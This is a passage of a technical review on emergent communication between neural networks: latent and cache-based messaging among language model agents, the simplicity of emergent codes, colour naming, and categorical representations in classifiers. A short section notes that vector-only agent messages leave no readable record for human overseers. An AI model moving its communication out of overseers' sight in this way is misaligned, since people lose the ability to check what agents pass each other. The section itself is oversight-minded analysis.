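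When both the image class and the label were unfamiliar, using word vectors as symbols helped only a little. Listeners trained with them chose correctly 58 per cent of the time, while those trained with one-hot symbols scored 50 per cent, which is chance.

### Language models that skip the words

Language model agents that work together normally communicate in text. The sender has to generate its message token by token, and the receiver has to process that text from scratch. Since 2023, researchers have tried passing on the sender's internal vectors instead. Some methods send hidden states, the activations that a layer produces for each token. Others send the key-value cache, which stores two vectors per token at every layer. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they take from it.

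The usual argument for sending hidden states instead of tokens is capacity. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods, gives a capacity of at most about 15 to 17 bits for a token and over 40,000 for a hidden state. But the second figure is the space needed to store the vector, which is a poor guide to how much of it a receiver uses. A sender can also convey more bits in text by using more tokens, as Liu acknowledges.

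Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, had one model plan a household task in a text-based simulation and another carry it out. The planner sent its last-layer hidden states, one for each token of its plan, and the researchers trained the second model to use them. At a size of 7 billion weights, the second model completed 70.5 per cent of tasks of a familiar kind, against 64.3 per cent when it received the plan as text. A model of the same size trained on complete written plans, which is a stronger comparison, completed 67.1 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, the model using hidden states completed 65.4 per cent and the one trained on written plans 64.9 per cent. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained on written plans did better overall, with 38.4 per cent against 36.9 per cent. The larger gain was in speed. After the researchers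 trained the planner to compress its message to as few as eight vectors, communication was up to 24 times faster.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a separate network to merge one model's cache into another's, without changing either model. In tests with a receiver of 0.6 billion weights and three senders, accuracy was on average 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the sender wrote an analysis for the receiver to read, and answers came 1.5 to 14 times faster. The largest speedup was with a sender that ignored instructions and wrote at great length, which partly explains the gain.

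The control conditions suggest that little of the gain in accuracy came from communication. Across four tests, the receiver averaged 37.0 per cent alone, 42.6 per cent with text from a second model, and 48.0 per cent with that model's cache. When a copy of the receiver replaced the second model, the average was still 46.4 per cent, so about 86 per cent of the gain from merging caches remained without a different model.

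Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this more directly. They studied LatentMAS, a system whose agents hand over their entire cache, which requires them to share the same architecture, as *KVMARK* (2026) explains. Zhang and Emu compared three conditions: no message, the sender's real message, and a message of similar length about a different problem from the same test. The table gives the effects on accuracy in percentage points, for models with 4 and 8 billion weights:

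| Test and model | Real message against none | Message about another problem against none | Real message against one about another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Competition mathematics, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On the competition problems, more than half of the improvement remained when the message was about the wrong problem. The samples were small, with 60 and 40 problems and one run each. The 95 per cent interval for the 6.7 points runs from 0.4 to 12.5, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the message's content, but a gain in accuracy can't prove that a receiver has understood a message.

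Text also has a practical advantage over vectors, because any model can read it. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave a receiver a passage with the answer blanked out and let it consult the cache of a sender that had read the full passage. When both were copies of the same model, the receiver answered 55.5 per cent of questions without training and 69.5 per cent after a little training, compared with 18 per cent without help. When the sender came from another family of models, accuracy never rose above the control condition. The method could also fail between closely related models. In a harder test with four senders, only one of which had the answer, an adapter trained on copies of the receiver worked as well with a version tuned to follow instructions (55 per cent) as with the copies, but not with versions tuned for programming (13 per cent) or mathematics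 (10 per cent).

Fu and colleagues connected models from different families, but they trained their merging network on 500,000 examples, while Deng and colleagues used 200. Such training is also specific to one pair of models. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) shrank the merging network from 956 to 13 megabytes. This version also works when the two models have read different texts, which the original did not allow. In early experiments with different texts, it was 8.5 times faster than text and gave 23 per cent more exactly correct answers. Deng and colleagues cite a less favourable result from a controlled study by Markus Wenzel (2026), in which vectors matched text but never beat it. All these experiments used fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current ones.

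### What a human reader loses

When agents communicate in text, their messages also give people a record to check. *Beyond tokens* recommends text wherever people need to oversee the exchange, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language. Text is an incomplete record because a model can omit what influenced it, but a reader can still see which plan one agent gave another.

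How much readable text remains depends on the method. In the uncompressed version of Du and colleagues' system, the planner's hidden states accompany a written plan that a person could read. The compressed version never writes the plan out in words, and the sender in *Cache-to-Cache* generates no tokens at all. The time savings come from skipping text generation, so the systems that leave no transcript gain the most speed.

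Messages that people can't read aren't necessarily private. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy by exposing less text. But *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of models that generate text by refining a whole passage in steps, points out that unreadable vectors may still carry sensitive information. A receiver that can use this information could also reveal it.

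One compromise is to combine text with vectors, as *HyLaT* (2026) does. People can then follow the text, but they would need a test like Zhang and Emu's, which swaps messages between problems, to find out how much the receiver's answer depends on the vectors.

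## What does a symbol channel do to the code that emerges?

A sender with 1,024 symbols can make up to 1,024 distinctions, but networks that learn to communicate with symbols often make far fewer. Some researchers think that the discreteness of the channel causes this, and that it also explains why human languages have so few colour words. There is good evidence that the networks' codes are simple, but weaker evidence that discreteness is the cause.

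### The least information that solves the task

The entropy of a code measures how much information its messages carry. If the sender uses message *m* with probability *p*(*m*), the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*)

If a sender always sends the same symbol, its messages have an entropy of 0. The entropy is 3 bits if it uses eight symbols equally often, and 10 bits if it uses all 1,024 equally often. If each input always gets the same symbol, the entropy also equals the information the messages carry about the input.

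*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) compared this figure with the least information needed to solve the task. In one game, the sender saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. The receiver saw the last few digits, got one symbol from the sender, and had to output all eight digits. A receiver that saw five digits needed only the other three, so eight symbols, or 3 bits, were enough. A sender that used a separate symbol for every number, at 8 bits, would have succeeded just as well. In the other game, the sender saw a picture of two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name the picture's class. The number of classes ranged from 2 to 100.

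In both games, the successful pairs used codes with close to the minimum entropy. The sender in the number game always saw all eight digits, but its messages carried more information only when the receiver needed more. This held for three training methods, including REINFORCE, which learns from rewards, and the Gumbel-softmax, which sends smooth mixtures of symbols during training. Lower Gumbel-softmax temperatures, which make the mixtures more like pure symbols, gave lower entropy.

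The exception was when the receiver could already see all eight digits. The sender's messages still carried a good deal of information, but the receiver ignored them. Kharitonov and colleagues showed this by shuffling the messages between inputs, which hardly changed the receiver's accuracy. The codes were therefore simple only where the receiver depended on them. They suggest that the pressure towards simple codes comes from coordination, since the receiver has to learn every distinction that the sender makes. It fits this explanation that entropy generally moved towards the minimum during training, whether it started above or below it.

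Factors other than discreteness also affect entropy. *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) tests a mathematical model of how networks come to favour certain words. In four environments, the model correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall with the temperature, the learning rate, the number of training steps, the number of available words, and the amount of experience collected between updates. An earlier paper on the model, *Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (2022), predicts that entropy falls during training but levels off above its minimum. If two training methods need different learning rates, a difference in entropy between them may have little to do with how discrete their messages are.

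A finite alphabet also doesn't guarantee a simple code. Assuming all the questions are equally common, the rounded messages about bank customers' questions carried about 10 bits, but naming one of the 77 topics takes at most 6.3. The huge number of possible messages may be one reason, because Kharitonov and colleagues found that entropy was further from the minimum when they allowed longer messages or a larger alphabet.

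### False labels and altered pictures

Kharitonov and colleagues also tested whether a simple code protects networks from overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that don't carry over to new data. They shuffled all the labels in a ten-class version of the picture game, so that a pair could only succeed in training by memorising them. Pairs connected by an ordinary continuous layer learned almost all the false labels within 150 passes through the data. Gumbel-softmax pairs at a temperature of 10 learned 80 per cent of them within 200 passes, while those at a temperature of 1 learned well under 20 per cent. When they shuffled only half the labels, the pairs at a temperature of 1 learned the true ones and remained accurate on new pictures. The other pairs went on to memorise the false labels and became less accurate.

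The channel was wide enough for the false labels, since a sender that had memorised them could have passed on the right one using only ten of its 1,024 symbols. The difficulty seems to lie in training through the channel. Low-temperature pairs memorised much more with an extra layer in the sender than with one in the receiver. The Gumbel-softmax's random noise also appears to be essential, because a channel with only the softmax gave no protection against memorisation.

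In another test, Kharitonov and colleagues changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the receiver's error. Pairs trained at a temperature of 0.1 lost the least accuracy. The researchers attribute this to well-separated categories, since a small change to a picture rarely moves it into a different category. But their attack takes a single step, based on how the error changes near the original picture. With a stepwise response, the error hardly changes except near a border between categories, so it gives little indication of how to change the pixels. An attack that searched in several steps might have reduced accuracy more.

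Kharitonov and colleagues conjecture that such benefits could explain why human language became discrete before people had infinitely many things to express. The protection against false labels depends on noise during training, so it is at best indirect evidence for the conjecture.

### Naming 330 colours

Unlike the number game, colours have no definite minimum, because a more specific word can always help to tell two similar shades apart. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) therefore asked how many distinctions networks would make when communicating about colours.

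The experiment used the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name them. In each round, the speaker network saw one chip, the target, and sent one of 1,024 words. The listener network saw the target and one other chip, the distractor, and had to pick out the target. The speaker had more words than there were chips, so it could have given every chip its own name.

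Both networks received colours as points in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The researchers set a minimum distance between target and distractor as a percentile of all the distances between chips. At the 50th percentile, the minimum was the median distance. When the minimum was below the 20th percentile, the chips were too similar for the networks to learn the game.

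### Measuring complexity and accuracy

Chaabouni and colleagues scored the codes with measures that other researchers had developed for human languages. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) proposes that languages compress colours into words by the information bottleneck, a general method for extracting the information one variable contains about another. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to personal pronouns, words such as "this" and "that", and tense markers.

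In this framework, a speaker's meaning is not a single chip. It is a probability distribution that is highest at the target and falls off over similar chips. The complexity of a code is the mutual information between meanings *M* and words *W*, which is how much a word reveals about the speaker's meaning:

*I*(*M*;*W*) = Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*w*|*m*) log₂ [*p*(*w*|*m*) / *p*(*w*)]

Accuracy is *I*(*W*;*U*), the mutual information between words and the chips themselves, *U*.

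A simple example has four equally common chips: light blue, dark blue, light green and dark green. The speaker is sure of the hue but not the shade, so each meaning puts a probability of 0.7 on the target and 0.3 on the other chip of the same hue. Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty, because all four chips are equally likely. The word "blue" leaves two equally likely chips, or 1 bit, so a code with the words "blue" and "green" has an accuracy of 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A code with a separate word for each chip leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.88 bits, so its accuracy is 2 − 0.88 = 1.12 bits.

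| Code | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.12 |
| "Blue" and "green" | 1 | 1 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.12 |

The information-bottleneck curve shows the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. The code with "blue" and "green" lies on the curve, while the code with "light" and "dark" lies far below it. The codes with one word and with four also lie on the curve, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how many distinctions a language should make. That depends on a number β, the weight given to accuracy, in the quantity that an efficient code minimises:

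*I*(*M*;*W*) − β*I*(*W*;*U*)

With β = 2, the single word scores 0, the pair "blue" and "green" scores −1, and the four words score −0.24, so the pair is best because it has the lowest score. The four words become better than the pair only when β exceeds about 8.4, because they add one bit of complexity but only 0.12 bits of accuracy.

### Codes near the limit

Chaabouni and colleagues ran the game at seven percentiles between 20 and 80, and 60 runs succeeded. All 60 codes were close to the information-bottleneck curve. Their distances from the curve and their complexities, which were between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, were within the human ranges. Seven equally common words with sharp borders would have a complexity of 2.8 bits.

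Both the human and the network codes matched values of β between 1 and 1.14. On the curve, a small increase in complexity adds 1/β times as much accuracy, so even for the most complex of these codes, accuracy would have increased at a rate of about 0.88 bits per additional bit of complexity. The codes were simple even though more complexity would have increased accuracy at nearly the same rate as before.

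The game itself also rewarded more complexity. To show this, Chaabouni and colleagues divided the colours into overlapping clusters with an algorithm, treated each cluster as a word, and looked for the simplest such code that won every round with an ideal listener. The table compares it with the most successful networks at three of the percentiles:

| Percentile | Complexity, clustering code (bits) | Complexity, networks (bits) | Networks' success rate |
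|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.45% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.79% |
| 80 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.78% |

The networks therefore stopped adding distinctions while they were still making mistakes. But the table exaggerates how unusual the simplicity of their codes was, because the last percentage point of success may require many extra words. A clustering code with a success rate of 98.79 per cent would be a fairer comparison at the 50th percentile, and its complexity might be much lower than 3.75 bits.

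### Did discreteness make the codes simple?

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues fixed the game at the 50th percentile and changed only the training method. REINFORCE, which uses pure symbols throughout, produced the simplest codes. It did so even though they had added a term that encourages speakers to vary their words, which should have made the codes more complex. The Gumbel-softmax produced more complex codes, and their complexity rose as the temperature went from 1 to 5 to 10. At 10, the codes were also clearly less efficient.

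Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the discrete channel acts as a bottleneck and that efficient naming may be a general property of discrete communication. But the temperature affected only training. When the researchers measured the codes, every speaker sent single words from the same list of 1,024. The experiment therefore compares discrete codes learned in different ways and doesn't test a code that stays continuous in use. The inefficiency at temperature 10 may come from the switch from mixtures to single words after training.

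The researchers' method of estimating complexity could also have contributed. They drew 25 words from the speaker for each chip, which overstates complexity if the speaker spreads its choices over many words. In an extreme case, a speaker that chose among all 1,024 words at random would convey nothing, but 25 draws per chip would give it an apparent complexity of about 5.3 bits. Its apparent accuracy would rise less, so it would look inefficient. The size of the overestimate depends on how widely the speakers trained at high temperatures spread their choices.

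Chaabouni and colleagues also analysed only runs with a success rate of at least 95 per cent, which could bias the comparison. The more discrete settings failed more often, and the researchers launched 180 runs with REINFORCE but 60 at each temperature. They attribute the failures to a stronger pressure towards simplicity. If so, the failed codes were too simple, and leaving them out made REINFORCE look less extreme than it was. If complex codes failed because the listener couldn't learn them, leaving them out would have the opposite effect. Kharitonov and colleagues plotted some failed runs of the number game, some with higher entropy than a successful run and some with lower. Reporting the complexity of the failed colour codes would help to show which explanation is right.

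An earlier experiment found little difference between continuous and discrete training. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020), a listener picked the target from all the chips, with a higher reward for a closer guess. Some speakers sent lists of 50 numbers with added noise during training, while others sent discrete symbols. Kågebäck and colleagues compared the resulting divisions of the colours with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among codes with seven words, the index averaged 0.54 between a code from continuous training and one from discrete training, 0.55 between two codes from discrete training, and 0.59 between two from continuous training.

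This doesn't refute Chaabouni and colleagues, because the comparison was between codes with the same number of words and so is weak evidence about complexity. The continuous channel also became nearly discrete during training, because the noise led speakers to concentrate each message on one of the 50 numbers. The two experiments show that efficient colour naming doesn't require human biology, but whether it requires symbols is still an open question.

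### Efficient codes unlike human ones

A code can be efficient without dividing colours as people do. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated 800 artificial codes with three to ten words. They centred each word's category on a random colour chip and made the word less likely for colours further from that chip. All the codes had a complexity between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, the range of the languages in the World Color Survey.

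These random codes tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38 per cent were unlike any language in the survey. Closeness to the curve is therefore weak evidence that a code is human-like. Chaabouni and colleagues also compared the categories directly, and found that the networks' categories were convex, like human ones, but differed in other respects.

Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would produce codes both efficient and human-like. In their simulations, a new speaker learns from 300 colour names produced by the previous generation's speaker. It then plays the game of Kågebäck and colleagues with a new listener, and both keep learning as they play. The next generation learns from this speaker's names, and the cycle repeats for up to 250 generations. The resulting codes were efficient, stayed within the human range of complexity even when 100 words were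 available, and resembled human languages more than the random codes did. When the simulations started from 302 of the efficient codes that were unlike any human language, the codes' average dissimilarity to the nearest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

Neither part of the process did as well alone. Learning without the game produced codes that were too simple, and about 6 per cent of them ended up with a single word for all colours. Playing the game without successive generations raised complexity well above the human range.

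The networks in the last result also used pure symbols and REINFORCE, but a symbol channel was not enough to keep their codes as simple as human ones. The reward may explain the difference. Chaabouni and colleagues' listeners only had to rule out one distractor, while Carlsson and colleagues' listeners were rewarded more the closer they came to the exact shade, which requires more information. If a code carries little more information than its task needs, the second task should produce a more complex code. The two experiments also used different networks and amounts of training, so this explanation needs a direct test.

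### Setting the complexity directly

Complexity can also be part of what networks train to control. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, trained pairs to maximise

λ_U *U* − λ_I *D* − λ_C *I*(*M*;*W*)

Here *U* is success in the game, *D* is the difference between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction of it, and the three λs weight the terms. In their method, VQ-VIB, the speaker produces a vector with some random variation and sends the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The randomness makes it possible to limit complexity during training.

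In a colour game with one distractor, the researchers first trained the pair with *U* and *D* weighted equally, then gradually raised the penalty λ_C. As the penalty rose, the code made fewer distinctions between colours. It passed through the whole human range of complexity while staying close to the information-bottleneck curve, and at a low complexity it used only five signals. The same alphabet could therefore support a simple or a complex code, depending on the penalty.

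For each human language, Tucker and colleagues also measured the dissimilarity to the nearest artificial code. It averaged 0.151 for VQ-VIB, 0.42 for one-hot symbols (which are all equally far apart) and 0.38 for an ordinary codebook. Even the theoretically best codes, which ignore success in the game, averaged 0.18. The one-hot and ordinary codebook speakers had trained only for success in the game. One-hot speakers that also trained with the other two terms did about as well as VQ-VIB, so the training objective seems to matter more than the kind of symbol.

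Part of the advantage may come from having more codes to choose from. Raising the penalty step by step produces codes at many levels of complexity, so one of them is more likely to be close to any given language.

Another experiment shows that a simpler code is not always better. Pairs learned to communicate about photographs of some kinds of object, then had to identify photographs of other kinds. The more weight training had given to reconstructing the speaker's meaning, the more often they succeeded. The simple codes of Kharitonov and colleagues protected networks from learning false labels, but a code that discards everything the training task doesn't need may lack information that a new task requires.

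Tucker and colleagues also compared the distances between messages with the distances between word vectors for the English names that people gave the photographs. The two matched best when the messages were about as informative as the English names, and less well when the messages became more informative.

### Colour words in context

People may call the same colour chip "purple" beside a green one and "magenta" beside another purple. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) studied networks that start with human words and adapt them to the situation. The networks first learned from about 12,400 examples of English speakers naming a colour shown with two others, then played a similar naming game with each other.

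The games improved communication but distorted the words. Zhang and colleagues measured convexity by finding the smallest convex region that contains all the colours a word names, and calculating what share of the colours in that region the word actually covers. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Condition | Success rate | Words used | Convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 |
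| After games with one listener | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| After games with 30 listeners | 92% | 21.7 | 0.31 |
| 30 listeners, more examples of rare words | 92% | 29.7 | 0.37 |
| English speakers | 100% | 49.0 | 0.32 |

The English speakers' success rate is 100 per cent only because the dataset leaves out failed rounds.

A single word could therefore cover scattered patches of colour, which works as long as the listener has learned the same patches. A finite alphabet keeps the words separate but doesn't ensure that each one names a compact category. The English data are not very convex by this measure either, so the networks with one listener were closer to people than the fall from 0.60 to 0.24 suggests.

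Zhang and colleagues suggest that a speaker with many listeners finds it harder to form private conventions with any of them. Their results are consistent with this, but they kept the total amount of training the same, so the single listener took part in all 30 passes through the training data and each of the 30 listeners in only one. Conventions may have been harder to form simply because each pair trained together less.

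## Does learning to classify make a network's representation categorical?

Unlike the networks in the colour games, an image classifier has no partner to agree on words with, but it also has a fixed, finite list of labels, and its last layer gives each label a probability. In experiments, trained classifiers usually stretch their representations near the borders between classes and compress them inside each class. The fixed labels don't require this, because the layers before the last can take any values. A classifier could keep a smooth representation and divide it into classes only at the last step, as in the thermometer example, where the heater switched abruptly although the messages filled their line evenly.

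Researchers have reported categorical perception in artificial networks since 1977. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal offer a theory of why it happens. They cite a 2000 paper by Damper and Harnad among the earlier models.

### Why stretching lowers the error

Suppose each input has a position *x* on a line, such as how far a shape has changed from a 4 into a 9. Shapes near the middle are ambiguous, so an input at *x* belongs to category *y* with some probability *P*(*y*|*x*). The network's hidden activations *r* are noisy, and the output layer estimates the category from them.

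Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's analysis divides the average loss into three parts. The ambiguity of the inputs sets a minimum that no network can go below. The decoding cost comes from an output layer that makes poor use of the activations. The coding cost is the information about the category that the input contains and the activations do not:

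*C*_coding = *I*(*Y*;*X*) − *I*(*Y*;*R*)

For a layer with many neurons, this is approximately

*C*_coding ≈ ½ ∫ [*F*_cat(*x*) / *F*_code(*x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*

where *p*(*x*) is how common inputs at *x* are. The cost is thus half the average ratio of two Fisher informations. The Fisher information of the category is

*F*_cat(*x*) = Σ_*y* *P*′(*y*|*x*)² / *P*(*y*|*x*)

where *P*′ is the slope of the probability. It is large where a small change in *x* makes a big difference to the probabilities, and close to 0 deep inside a category. It depends only on the inputs and their labels. The Fisher information of the code is

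*F*_code(*x*) = −∫ *P*(*r*|*x*) [∂² ln *P*(*r*|*x*) / ∂*x*²] d*r*

and measures how precisely the activations indicate *x*. If each neuron's activation is a function *f_i*(*x*) plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, this reduces to Σ *f_i*′(*x*)² / σ². That is the squared speed at which the representation moves as *x* changes, divided by the variance of the noise.

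Take a boundary at *x* = 0 where the probability of one of two categories follows a logistic curve of slope 2:

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

With two categories, *F*_cat is *P*′² / (*P*(1 − *P*)), which here equals 4*P*(1 − *P*). At the boundary, *P* is 0.5 and *F*_cat is 1.0. Two units away, *P* is 0.982 and *F*_cat is 0.07.

Now suppose that only these two inputs occur, equally often, and that the network's average *F*_code is limited to 10. If the network is equally sensitive to both, the coding cost is 0.027. If *F*_code rises to 15.8 at the boundary and falls to 4.2 at the other input, the cost falls to 0.020, the lowest possible under this limit. Extra sensitivity reduces the cost most where the category is uncertain, but the limit means that sensitivity must then be lower where the category is clear. The representation therefore stretches near the boundary and shrinks elsewhere.

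### How much stretching to expect

The argument depends on a limit to the network's sensitivity. If the network could increase its sensitivity everywhere without limit, it would not need to favour the boundary. The kind of limit also determines the shape of the best code. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) considers a limit on the total information that the activations carry about the input, as in the information bottleneck. Under this limit, *F*_code should be proportional to *F*_cat. If the limit is on the average *F*_code, as in the example of two inputs, *F*_code should be proportional to the square root of *F*_cat.

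Sensitivity determines how well a reader can tell two inputs apart. For two inputs separated by a small step δ*x*, the discriminability *d*′ of an ideal reader is

*d*′ = δ*x* √*F*_code(*x*)

The table gives *d*′ for steps of 0.1, when *F*_code is 100 at the boundary:

| Distance from boundary | Probability of likelier category | *F*_cat | *d*′, *F*_code proportional to *F*_cat | *d*′, *F*_code proportional to √*F*_cat |
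|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The reader, judging which of two inputs was further to the right, would be correct 76 per cent of the time at a *d*′ of 1.00 and 57 per cent of the time at a *d*′ of 0.27. Discrimination inside a category is poor but better than chance, as it is in people. The theory therefore supports the weaker form of categorical perception, in which discrimination peaks at the boundary, but not the stronger claim that listeners hear only labels.

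Ordinary training doesn't explicitly impose either limit. Noise, the number of neurons and penalties on large weights all restrict a network, but nobody has shown that together they amount to either limit. The theory is therefore more reliable at predicting where the representation will stretch than how much it will stretch.

Stretching is also weaker than clustering. Suppose *F*_code is proportional to *F*_cat, the noise is the same everywhere, and the inputs are evenly spaced from −3 to 3. The third of the inputs closest to the boundary then takes up 59 per cent of the length of the representation. The points are sparse around the boundary and crowded towards the ends, but there is no gap, so occupancy is clustered only to a degree.

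### Turning a 4 into a 9

To test the theory, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal needed images that change gradually from one category to another. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, moved in small steps between the compressed versions of two images, and decoded each step into a new image. This produced a plausible digit at every step, whereas averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 only superimposes the two digits.

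They gave these images to a separate digit classifier with two hidden layers and measured the cosine distance between its representations of neighbouring images, before and after training. Before training, the distances along one series from 4 to 9 were roughly constant. After training, they had a clear peak where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9, and this effect was stronger in the second hidden layer than in the first. Since the distances were roughly constant before training, the peak probably did not come from uneven steps between the images.

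They then repeated the test with three hidden layers and 1,650 series between many pairs of digits. On average, all three layers had a peak, and it was larger in deeper layers. The researchers had discarded series whose boundary lay near one end and series that passed through a third digit, such as a 4 that briefly looked like a 7 before becoming a 9. The result therefore applies to pairs of digits with a direct border between them.

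Cosine distance exaggerates such peaks relative to *d*′. For small angles, it grows with the square of the angle, so a peak four times as high as its surroundings corresponds to a *d*′ only about twice as high. But cosine distance is a good substitute for *F*_code itself. In *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023) added noise to a network's last hidden layer to calculate *F*_code exactly. Along a series from 4 to 9, *F*_code rose and fell almost exactly as the cosine distance did.

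The peak can arise from neurons that respond gradually rather than switching on and off. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the responses of individual neurons along the digit series in 2025, many changed smoothly, with their steepest slopes around the boundary. The layer's overall sensitivity comes from adding up these slopes.

### Cats, dogs and depth

For photographs, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a convolutional network, in which most layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. They trained it on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs until it classified about 95 per cent of new ones correctly. They then used a circular series of 28 images, made by an image generator that another team had trained on different photographs. The series went from a dog to a cat, then to a different cat, then to a different dog, and back to the first dog. The stretches from cat to cat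 and from dog to dog served as controls because they did not cross the boundary between the two categories.

In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart only when they fell on either side of the border between cats and dogs. In the early layers, distances did not peak at the border. They followed the differences between the pixels and were largest where a tongue appeared in the dog's mouth. The last convolutional layers were sensitive to changes within a category, but more sensitive to the border. Because the representation became categorical gradually, whether this network has categories depends on the layer.

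A series of images tests only the path that the experimenter chooses. To describe a whole layer, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated a categoricality index. They measured the distances between 1,000 pairs of images from the same class and 1,000 pairs from different classes, then took the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If 80 per cent of the within-class distances but only 20 per cent of the between-class distances are below 0.3, and no other threshold gives a larger difference, the index is 0.6. The index ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Unlike a comparison of averages, it depends on how widely the distances vary.

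In a digit classifier with three dense layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the index rose with depth and was higher than in an untrained network at every layer. In a convolutional digit classifier, the index was no higher in the first layer than in an untrained one, but it then rose and was highest in the final dense layer. The pattern was the same in VGG16, a network with 16 weight layers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its early convolutional layers hardly differed from those of an untrained copy, and its last two dense layers had the highest scores.

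Depth alone does not explain the weaker effect in convolutional layers, since even the first dense layer of the dense digit network scored higher than the convolutional layers of the other network. The effect may be weaker because the output of a convolutional layer depends on where in the image each feature occurs. Two 4s written in slightly different places can then have quite different representations, which increases the distances within a class.

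The theory also predicts that layers with more stretched borders tolerate more dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some activations, since noise inside a category rarely changes the answer. In a network with two hidden layers trained on small photographs, the best dropout rate rose from the input to the second hidden layer. This is weak support, because noise at the input damages everything the later layers compute, which could produce the same pattern without any stretching.

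### The peak is near the boundary, not always on it

The 2021 theory treated the input as a position on a line. The 2025 version by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal covers networks with many layers and inputs with many dimensions, but assumes that only a few underlying features matter for the category. Training then has to find a space of features that keeps the information about the category, and stretch that space in the right places. With two categories, *F*_cat is zero in every direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the representation should stretch across the border between them but not along it. The researchers trained a network on three overlapping categories in a plane, and near the borders it was most sensitive in the direction across them, as predicted.

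The analysis also gave a result they had not expected. With two categories, let *L*(*x*) be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On a line,

*F*_cat(*x*) = *P*(*x*)(1 − *P*(*x*)) *L*′(*x*)²

The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is always largest at the boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5. But *L*′, the slope of *L*, may be larger somewhere else. If the inputs in each category follow a normal distribution with the same spread, *L* is a straight line and the peak is exactly on the boundary. If the spreads differ, *L* curves and the peak moves towards the wider category. The formula gives these positions for two equally common categories centred at −1 and 1:

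| Spread of category at −1 | Spread of category at 1 | Boundary | Peak of *F*_cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

In the second row the difference is too small to notice in most experiments. In the third it is more than a quarter of the distance between the two centres, and at the peak the wider category already has a probability of 72 per cent. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal conclude that the peak is usually very close to the boundary, but this holds only if the categories are fairly compact or similar in spread. A discrimination peak slightly to one side of the point where labels switch is therefore not evidence against categorical perception.

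### When training continues after the last mistake

The theory assumes that some inputs are ambiguous and that the network learns their true probabilities. In practice, engineers often keep training a classifier long after it gets every training image right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last hidden layer in this period. They trained three types of network on seven image collections and found the same four trends, which they named neural collapse:

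1. The representations of all training images in a class move towards a single point, the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The weight vector that the output layer uses for each class lines up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

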